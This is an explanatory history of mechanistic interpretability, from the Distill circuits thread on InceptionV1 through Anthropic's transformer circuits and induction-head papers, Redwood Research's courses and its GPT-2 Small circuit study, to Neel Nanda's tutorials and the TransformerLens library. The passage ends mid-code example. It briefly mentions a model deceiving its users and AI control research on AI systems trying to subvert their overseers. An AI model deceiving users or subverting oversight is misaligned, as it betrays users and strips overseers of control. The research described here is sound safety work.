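# How mechanistic interpretability grew from the Distill circuits thread into a broad research field

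## The Distill circuits thread and the ideas it introduced, 2020–2021

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. The name dates from 2020, when a handful of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, began a series of short articles about one image-recognition model in the online journal Distill. Within about five years, hundreds of people were working in the field, many of whom had entered it through free tutorials, public lists of open problems and short mentoring programmes. It is still unclear how much of the growth came from this teaching and how much from research results, funding, hiring and the relabelling of older work. Researchers also disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability, although most use vocabulary coined or popularised in the Distill articles.

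### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are the weights and b is the constant. This output is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

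A training procedure, not a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them in small steps until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. The result is a file of numbers, often millions of them, with no explanation of what they do. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2023), who led the Distill work, compares this file to a compiled computer program. In ordinary software, somebody writes source code and then compiles it into a binary that the machine can run. Training a neural network goes straight from the goal to the binary, without any source code. On this picture, mechanistic interpretability aims to recover something like the source code.

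A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a wheel or the topic of a text. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature, and its activation is high when the picture contains a curve and low when it does not. But a feature can also be spread over several neurons, so *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Distill series, defined features as directions, meaning weighted mixtures of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Many of the circuits in the series have fewer than a dozen features.

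The concept of a feature is loosely defined. Olah told an audience in 2023 that he had no very compelling definition, and that the best demonstration he could offer came from toy problems, where the researcher chooses the features in advance.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits harder to trace. InceptionV1, the image model studied in the Distill thread, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle trait shared by cats and cars that could explain this and found none. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which cannot be examined separately.

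Superposition is the explanation that Olah and colleagues proposed. On this hypothesis a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The geometry allows it. In a space of n dimensions only n directions can all stand at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore hold many more features than neurons at the price of some interference, and the price stays low so long as the overlapping features rarely occur together. (Nick Cammarata, the essay's second author, returned to the polysemantic neurons in 2026 with a new reading of them.)

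Two other tools appear often in the later history, though neither came from the Distill articles. The first, activation patching, replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. If a language model completes one sentence with "Paris" and a similar one with "Rome", a researcher can copy a single activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes, the output depends on that activation.

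A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers use it to address the problem of polysemantic neurons, because the features it finds are often easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

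### One model and three claims

Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and built several tools to do so. Gabriel Goh extended the work and discovered the first of the patterns that recur across circuits. Cammarata then took it up, traced much larger circuits and studied in detail the neurons that respond to curves, while Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the software with them. All six are listed as OpenAI authors on *Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020.

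The Circuits thread concentrated on InceptionV1, a classic model that sorts photographs into categories. The model has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill's front page for the series called a large number but one that a group effort could tackle. It proposed going through the model neuron by neuron. The journal used the term "thread" for a collection of short articles on a narrow topic, open to additions, which readers were to treat as early and exploratory research. Of the nine articles, one surveys the first five layers of the model, several cover curve detectors and other families of neurons, and the last ones cover how to visualise weights and larger patterns in how neurons are organised.

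*Zoom In* set out the programme in three claims, modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied just as rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues intended the parallel with Schwann as a warning, because two of his claims survive in modern biology but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, proved badly wrong. They called their own claims speculative and thought a strong statement worth making even if part of it proved false.

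Researchers did not agree on any of this in 2020. Some had reported neurons with recognisable meanings, while others held that image models mostly pick up texture and local patterns, and that neurons which look meaningful had misled the people studying them. Interest in network internals predated the Distill thread. Barez and colleagues point to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 showed edge detectors in the early layers of an image model and more complex patterns in the deeper ones, and to researchers who inspected the neurons of text models by hand in 2015 and 2016. The Distill group added the attempt to explain the connections as well as the neurons, and to do so for an entire model. Dario Amodei calls Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme of this kind. Amodei is hardly neutral, as chief executive of Anthropic, where Olah later worked, but he has a fair point.

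### How InceptionV1 detects a car

The car detector is probably the easiest circuit to follow. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every place in the image. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, say five by five, with one for each relative position. A positive weight in the top row raises the later neuron's activation when the earlier neuron is active in the upper part of the window, and a negative weight lowers it.

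A neuron in a layer past the middle of the model responds to cars. Its inputs from the previous layer include neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. The grids of weights connecting these neurons to the car neuron mean little on their own. Once a researcher knows what the input neurons detect, the weights can be read as roughly a definition of a car, with windows in the upper part, wheels in the lower part and a car body with them. The same parts in the wrong places should activate the neuron less.

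One objection is that the definition is only as good as the labels on its parts, such as the claim that the "wheel" neuron detects wheels. The Distill researchers labelled neurons with pictures made by feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds strongly. When an audience member pressed Olah on this in 2023, he answered that the pictures serve as variable names and the weights are the code. Anyone who doubts the wheel detector can trace it back through its inputs in the previous layer, and so on to the pixels, though he conceded that this is a lot of work.

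In the next layer, the model spreads the car feature across several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, dogs in particular, rather than keeping or improving its car detector as one might expect. Suppose that three neurons each respond to a different aspect of dogs and that all three also respond weakly to cars. A later layer can still tell the two apart if cars produce their own combination of activations and if cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. The model has then stored "car" without giving it a neuron of its own. This circuit led Olah and colleagues to speak of superposition. It counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model could not separate cars from dogs, because the model had done so one layer earlier. They conjectured that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, but one circuit in one model could not settle whether that was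 the reason.

### How strong the evidence was

The thread's strongest example is the family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons respond to artificial curves at the right angle but not to straight lines or sharp corners. As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts. The remaining arguments come from circuits. The weights feeding the neurons implement a recognisable method for finding curves, the neurons that use the output detect things like circles and spirals, and someone who understands the method can write the weights by hand.

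The group carried out the last and most demanding of these tests. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors from scratch. Olah reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for the computer-vision conference CVPR, that by mid-2020 the group already had a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

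A second kind of test is to damage a circuit and see whether the predicted fault appears. InceptionV1 detects dog heads along two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron combines them to detect heads facing either way. Olah showed that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks makes the model start misclassifying animals that face right. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to be judged by predictions of this sort, as a natural science is. At the time, researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. A claim about a small circuit can at least be shown to be wrong, though Olah and colleagues acknowledged that it covers far less than a claim about what the whole model does.

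There is much less evidence beyond these cases. The researchers acknowledged that curve detectors might occasionally respond to something else, and that many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. In his CVPR talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers, where features are simplest. Even by the group's own estimate, most of the model remained unexplained, including much of the part that distinguishes one object from another.

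Universality had the weakest support, and *Zoom In* described the only evidence for it as "anecdotal". The paper reported two features that appeared in all four of the well-known image models it cited. One was curve detectors, and the other was neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Two simple features in a few models of the same general type are not enough to establish a general rule. The claim has gained some support since. Olah says that follow-up work found neurons of the second kind in mice after researchers had first found them in artificial networks, but he describes this as wild speculation from a few data points.

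### Why "mechanistic"

When the thread began, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an output. For a photograph that the model labels "dog", a saliency map might highlight the ears and the snout. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and place its first public use in the thread. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" appears in the note on author contributions, which describes Olah's 2018 work as an attempt to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

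Years later, as a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode with Dario Amodei (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah explained the choice of the word "mechanistic". He and his colleagues wanted to distinguish their work from saliency maps and similar methods. A saliency map may show what influenced the model's output, if one can make the method work at all, but it does not show what algorithm the model runs on the pixels. The contrast was timely because several groups had already published doubts about saliency methods. However, the contrast was with work in computer vision, and the new label did not reflect the work of language model researchers, who had been analyzing neurons and internal representations since about 2016, mostly without using the word "mechanistic".

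### An open project with few people in it

The purpose of the journal Distill helps explain why this field later put so much effort into teaching. Olah started Distill partly to reduce what he calls research debt, according to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The term comes from *Research Debt*, an essay Olah and Carter (2017) published in Distill, and means the backlog of ideas that nobody has digested and explained properly, which each newcomer must struggle through alone.

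Olah and Carter's argument is partly about the effort of explaining and understanding ideas. In a group of N researchers, each explains their own ideas once but has to understand the ideas of the N − 1 others. The effort per person therefore grows as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. When explanations are poor, b is large, and at some size people give up on following each other and specialize. Putting more work into a lowers b, so the size a field can sustain depends on how well its members explain their ideas. The essay has no data on how real fields grew to support this argument. Olah and Carter also complained that academia did not count a good explanation as a real research contribution, even though it often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. People who wanted to do such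 work had no career path and nowhere to learn it.

The thread offered, on a small scale, much of what the field later provided to beginners. Distill invited short articles and critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and ran the project through #circuits, a Slack channel that anyone could join. People who did not know where to begin could ask there for a small project. The figures were interactive. In *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, readers could click on a pictured neuron to open an online explorer of its weights. Several articles came with code notebooks that reproduced their results. Olah's CVPR slides ended with an invitation to the Slack channel and a page of open questions, including when meaningful features form, how common polysemantic neurons are, and how circuits develop during training.

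Outsiders could contribute to the thread, but earlier contributors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill also allowed itself to publish invited content without peer review, as long as it marked that content clearly.

Few people accepted the open invitation to contribute to the thread. In mid-2020, by Olah's count, the Slack channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 took an active part and about ten, from several institutions, worked on circuits projects. The thread's citation lists all nine participants. Six had already signed *Zoom In*, and the three who joined over the following year were Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. The thread's list of "articles and comments" contains only articles, though *Zoom In* thanks three people for detailed feedback in the channel. The thread was more successful at finding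 an audience than at recruiting authors. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recommended *Zoom In* to readers concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Hubinger's 2020 linkpost to the essay praised it for testable claims on which one might be able to "build a field".

On 2 July 2021, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced that the journal would pause for a year and warned that the pause might become indefinite, which it did. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. Some early articles had each taken more than 50 hours of their help with diagrams, writing and the structure of the argument. The editors had come to think that a journal was a poor way to mentor people, because they worked with whoever happened to submit, began only after the author had laid the foundations of an article, and then had to accept or reject the work of someone they had coached. It would be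 better, they wrote, for mentors to choose people who share their interests, start early in a project, and take on only as many people as they can help properly. They had also stopped believing that a journal could win academic respect for explanatory work, and expected most authors to publish on their own websites instead. Existing threads could continue, but the circuits thread had published its last article in April.

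## From image models to language models, and the first training outside the lab, 2021 to early 2023

By the summer of 2021 Olah had moved to Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded that year. There he turned from image models to transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. He and his new colleagues published their first results that December on their own website, in a series called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to its home page, the Distill thread inspired the series, and the group would once have submitted the work to Distill, but the journal was on hiatus.

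Of the nine people who wrote the Distill thread, only Olah was among the 25 people who wrote the first Anthropic paper, though Goh, Cammarata and Voss appear in its acknowledgements. Olah's main collaborators were Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. Nanda, who came to Anthropic after a Cambridge degree and several research internships, later became the field's most active teacher.

### The residual stream and the two halves of an attention head

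A language model takes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, called its embedding. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

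Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account on this running total, which they called the residual stream:

final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

The residual stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays available to every later layer unless one of them subtracts it. Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can also work out how strongly layer 2 affects layer 9, for example, by multiplying layer 2's output weights by layer 9's input weights, a shortcut that was not available in InceptionV1.

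A layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They concluded that the stream must hold its contents in superposition, which is a large part of why they preferred to study the paths between components rather than the stream itself.

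Transformers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. The MLP layers consist of neurons much like those described earlier, and they process each position in the text separately. The attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Programmers usually compute all the heads in a layer together because that is faster. Elhage and colleagues showed that the result is the same as running each head separately and adding the outputs, so researchers can study a head by itself.

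For one head, the output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes those shares from the products xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, which it then rescales so that they add up to one. The four weight matrices therefore only matter in pairs. W_Qᵀ W_K, the query-key or QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_O W_V, the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the prediction.

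A thought experiment in the paper shows why the two can be treated separately. The model runs once to record where every head attends, then runs again with those attention patterns held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the second run involves only multiplication and addition, so the contribution of each earlier token to each logit can be calculated directly from the weights.

### From word pairs to an algorithm

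Elhage and colleagues applied this to models far smaller than anything in commercial use, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. A model with no layers can only learn which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A model with one attention layer also learns patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the score of a third. The researchers could list these patterns from the weights, and the list explained some odd mistakes. The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", while the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is a small finding about a toy model, but it shows how knowing the mechanism can explain an error that makes no sense from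 the outside.

By the paper's measure, 10 of the one-layer model's 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens. Whether the researchers had fully understood the model depends partly on what counts as understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a huge database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but it involved too many entries for anyone to keep them all in mind.

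Adding a second layer lets its heads use the output of heads in the first. In the two-layer model the group examined, the main use of this was the induction head, which Olah had discovered. An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B.

Take a text in which A stands at position 1, B at position 2, and A again at position 9, where the model must now predict position 10. The computation needs two heads:

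1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies what it finds. At position 2 it adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with these records rather than with the tokens themselves. The current token is A, and the record at position 2 is also A, so the head attends from position 9 to position 2.
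3. The token at position 2 is B. The induction head's OV circuit copies it, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

A single head that searched for A would find position 1, where A is, and copying from there would only predict A again. The previous-token head in effect shifts the labels by one place, so the second head's search for A leads to the token that followed it. Because the second head depends on the first, ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads.

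The mechanism does not depend on what A and B are, so Elhage and colleagues tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English does not help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the mechanism. A matrix that copies or matches tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on a measure of how positive the eigenvalues were, for both their QK and their OV circuits.

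A bug in the group's software had affected the diagram of which heads fed into which. In a later correction, Olah reported that the link from the previous-token head was as important as first reported, but that two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit described above is therefore the minimal version, and even this tiny model contained a slightly more complicated one.

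The missing MLP layers were a much bigger limitation. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so one could understand less than a third of a real model without them. The group had tried to interpret MLP neurons and mostly failed, which it attributed to superposition. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that their mathematics was new. Others had already derived much of it, and academic researchers had been studying attention heads in language models for years. The group saw its contribution as using the mathematics to give a complete account of how a model reaches its output.

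### Did induction heads explain in-context learning?

Three months later, the group's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the far more ambitious proposal that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at prediction as it reads further into a text, without any change to its weights. Users exploit this by putting a few examples of a task into the prompt.

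They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error, or loss, between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They defined induction heads by behaviour instead of by weights, because nobody could yet analyse the weights of large models with MLP layers. A head counted as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit. The study covered 34 models, from one-layer toy models to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

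In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the measured difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models showed neither the bump nor the heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had already appeared. They also became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake that induction heads should cause because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

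Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. First they changed the architecture. An induction head needs the keys, the vectors that the head searches through, to carry information about the preceding token. The researchers supplied this directly by letting each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

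with s a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too. They did, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

The second intervention was ablation, which means removing heads from trained models. It showed that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from the induction heads. This is by far the best evidence in the paper, but the group had no such ablations for its full-scale models.

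For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. Some heads that met the strict definition in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads seem to follow a looser rule, in which something resembling A predicts something resembling B.

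Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" rating in the last cell looks generous. The researchers had about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for each small one, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. They also could not rule out that the sudden change is the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, in which case induction heads would be only one of several mechanisms that appear together. Large models have room for many more such combinations than small ones. Even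 if induction heads dominate when the change occurs, 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, other mechanisms could take over later.

After the change, the difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, though the large model is much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins, so the score leaves out much of what distinguishes a large model from a small one. The score also does not measure how well a model performs tasks specified by examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

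The weaker claim, that induction heads exist and matter in real language models, has held up well. Nanda told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the group had found them in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Olah noted in February 2023 that several other researchers had reproduced the general results. These findings considerably strengthened the universality claim in *Zoom In*, which had rested on a couple of simple visual features. Nanda also worried that interpretability research might speed up AI development, because researchers designing a new architecture had compared their model with induction heads and perhaps taken inspiration from them.

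### What Anthropic released and what it kept

Of the things Anthropic published besides papers, the most useful for a learner was probably a set of exercises with answers, a supplement to the framework paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The student writes the weights of attention heads by hand. In the first exercise, the student uses a toy residual stream of 16 dimensions to build two heads that each attend to the previous token, arranged so that together they also carry a little information from two tokens back. In later exercises, the student builds an induction head in two ways. One is the method described above, and the other copies the position of the earlier A and then shifts it forward by one. The group had seen evidence of this second method in GPT-2. The researchers had worked through these problems themselves to make sure they were not glossing over anything. Making curve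 detectors by hand had served much the same purpose in the Distill thread.

Anthropic also released videos. *Transformer Circuit Videos*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, compares them to talks on early results at a research group's meeting, recorded for colleagues at other institutions, and warns that errors are very possible. Anthropic expected them to interest mainly people who were already trying to reverse-engineer networks. They covered material on induction heads that the group had not yet written up. The Alignment Forum post *Transformer Circuits*, which announced the paper to AI safety researchers, pointed out that the videos went into even more detail.

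Anthropic's *PySvelte*, a library for making interactive diagrams from Python, came with a notice in capitals that it was totally unsupported and that many features would not work until users wrote their own configuration file. Anthropic archived the repository on 23 December 2021, the day after the framework paper appeared, so nobody could contribute changes.

The most important tool was used only inside the company. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes software that lets a researcher connect to a running model from a notebook, read any internal activation, and replace it with another value. To ablate a neuron, a researcher writes a short function that sets its activation to zero and attaches the function to a named point in the model. Garcon also works on models too large for one computer. The team used it for essentially all its interpretability work, even on small models,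 because connecting to a server with the model already loaded gave a first result sooner.

Anthropic staff had an internal website, built on Garcon, where they could look up the texts that most activated a neuron or edit a text and watch the activations change. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines long but depended heavily on Anthropic's other code, so the team published its design and invited people at other AI labs to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar. This could help companies with engineers to spare, but it was of little help to students. When Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, he lacked these tools too, so he created TransformerLens, a free library whose core features he modelled on Garcon.

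A determined outsider could learn how the Anthropic group thought about transformers from the papers and exercises. But outsiders still had to build the tools before they could do the research, and they had nobody to answer their questions.

### Redwood Research's courses

In January 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a three-week in-person course for people who could already program and wanted to work on AI safety. Participants worked in pairs through long coding exercises, in which they built a transformer from basic components. Interpretability was one of several subjects. Redwood repeated the course that summer, and the ARENA programme later built on its materials.

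The following winter Redwood ran the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Unlike MLAB, which was a course, REMIX had a group of mostly junior people do research in parallel, each trying to explain some behaviour of a small language model. Redwood was betting that many newcomers with a shared method could divide up the work and produce explanations faster than a few experts.

The shared method was causal scrubbing, which Redwood's researchers had developed to test explanations of a network. The researcher first states which internal values matter for a behaviour and what information each one carries. A program then replaces every value with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the model's performance falls, the explanation has left something out. This replaces a judgement that the circuit looks right with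 a measurement, which is valuable when beginners are producing the circuits. Redwood's researchers had already applied the method to induction heads. In his notes of February 2023, Olah credited them with a more rigorous description of what those heads do.

During 2023, Redwood shifted its main effort from this line of work to AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers.

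### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

Redwood's best-known interpretability result from this period was *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of one grammatical task that Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt published in November 2022. Shlegeris was one of Redwood's leaders and Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley, but the three lead authors were just starting their research careers. The team studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. OpenAI had released the model in 2019 and anyone could download it, so the team did not need access to a company's internal models.

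The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 Small almost always gives it a higher probability than "John". Wang and his colleagues generated many such sentences from templates and measured this difference as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

The researchers used path patching to find the heads responsible. This method refines activation patching by replacing a head's output only along a chosen route, such as to the final logits or to the queries of one later head. They started from the output and looked for the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on back to the names.

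The circuit they found contains 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discounts the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" to the first. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect it too, by the route described above, confirming that the induction mechanism from the toy models plays a part in an ordinary sentence. The S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

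The two remaining groups were a surprise. Negative name-movers lower the score of the correct name, and the researchers could only guess why. Backup name-movers do little in normal operation, but they took over when the researchers disabled the name-movers. Someone who had tested the name-movers only by removing them would therefore have concluded that they hardly mattered. This was a clear example of a problem Olsson and colleagues had warned about, that removing one head can understate its importance if another does something similar.

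Wang and his colleagues put their explanation through three tests:

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit can do the task alone. With every head outside it reduced to an average output, the circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the right name.
- Completeness asks whether anything is missing. If the circuit is complete, then disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect on both. This was roughly so for many choices of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the circuit and the model came far apart.
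- Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each of the 26, the researchers found a setting in which removing it changed the result.

Completeness was the one test the circuit did not really pass, and the authors acknowledged gaps in their understanding. The high faithfulness score applies only to sentences of this kind. In a single line about the study in his notes of February 2023, Olah described the circuit as complex but pointed out that the analysis covered only a narrow range of texts. The explanation concerns attention heads and covers little of the MLP layers, which the Anthropic group had been unable to explain.

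Even so, the study was better suited to recruiting new researchers than the earlier work. The framework paper had explained toy models in detail, and the induction-heads paper had made broad claims about large models that few people could access. Wang, Variengien and Conmy took a small but real language model and traced one narrow behaviour from the first names in the prompt to the final prediction. The same procedure would work for other behaviours of the same model, so a newcomer could choose one and start studying it.

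## The free tutorials, the software library and the lists of open problems, from 2022

At the end of 2022, a beginner who wanted to trace another circuit in GPT-2 Small needed software, some background knowledge and a suitable question. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda worked independently to supply all three for free. He wrote the TransformerLens library, a getting-started guide, a long glossary and a list of research problems, and he recorded videos in which he talked through papers or did research on camera.

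Nanda explained his motives in the introduction to the problem list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began publishing in December 2022. A capable model might do a task well because it is helpful or because it is deceiving its users, and he thought nobody could tell which without looking at how it does the task. He was also offended that programs could write fluent English when nobody knew how to write such a program in ordinary code. When AXRP asked him in February 2023 why he did this work, he first said that it is "just really fun".

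He also thought the field was short of people. Newcomers may wonder why nobody has tried an obvious experiment, and in the TransformerLens documentation he tells them that there aren't enough researchers. If he was right, a month spent helping others start could produce more research than a month spent on his own experiments.

### Advice for beginners

Few other people were writing such material, and Nanda's guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, opens with an apology for linking mostly to his own. He mainly advises readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. In most machine learning an experiment takes hours or days, but a simple test on a small language model takes minutes. He sees no sharp boundary between reading and research, since a reader can load the model used in a paper and check the paper's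 claims directly.

Each step in the guide has a test of whether the learner is ready to move on. The first test is to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The next is to work through Callum McDougall's exercises on TransformerLens and induction heads, now part of the ARENA course, and understand 80% of the solutions. An optional step is to read Nanda's glossary and know roughly what 80% of its sections cover. Nanda deliberately set a low bar because he thought people easily overestimate how much general machine learning they need first.

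Once learners knew the basics, they could replicate a paper and build on it, choose a listed problem, or read widely. Nanda recommended replicating and extending a paper to anyone without a preference. This involved asking which of the paper's claims looked most suspicious, which results the researchers might have cherry-picked, and where their techniques would break. Readers could prepare for the framework paper, the induction-heads paper and Redwood's study of GPT-2 Small by watching Nanda's video walkthroughs.

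Nanda also warned in the guide that the most common mistake he saw among junior researchers was inventing an elaborate explanation for something simple. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Paris" after a long passage about France. It may be using geographical knowledge, or it may just be copying "Paris" from an earlier line. Nanda told readers to check first whether word pairs, copying or induction could explain a behaviour, and then to edit the prompt in ways that should break their hypothesis.

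Beginners could run models up to GPT-2 Medium for free on Colab, a Google service that runs code in a browser. Nanda weakly recommended a paid alternative at $8 a month. He thought models with more than about 7 billion parameters were not worth a beginner's effort.

The glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is informal and full of digressions, which Nanda invited bored readers to skim. In one of the research videos, he trains a small model and partly works out its algorithm in real time. Papers usually leave out this part of the work, including the wrong turns, so the recordings let people outside a research group see it. Nanda also built Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several language models.

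### How TransformerLens works

A transformer computes many intermediate values when making a prediction and normally discards them. TransformerLens, which Nanda first called EasyTransformer, gives each one a name and lets the user read or change it. For example, `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream just after layer 6, counting from zero.

As in Garcon, the user does this with a hook, a short function attached to one of the named points. When the computation reaches that point, the program passes the current value to the function and continues with the result.

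Hooks turn activation patching into a short exercise. StefanHex, a participant in the winter 2022 round of the mentoring programme SERI MATS, wrote a tutorial meant to get readers doing practical research within a weekend. It uses the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which GPT-2 Small continues with "Hart". To find out where the model keeps the surname, the researcher runs a second text that differs only in having "Carroll" in place of "Hart", and copies part of its residual stream into the first run:

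```python
_, saved = model.run_with_cache("Her name was Alex Carroll. When Alex")

def swap(stream, hook):
    stream[:, 5] = saved[hook.name][:, 5]
    return stream

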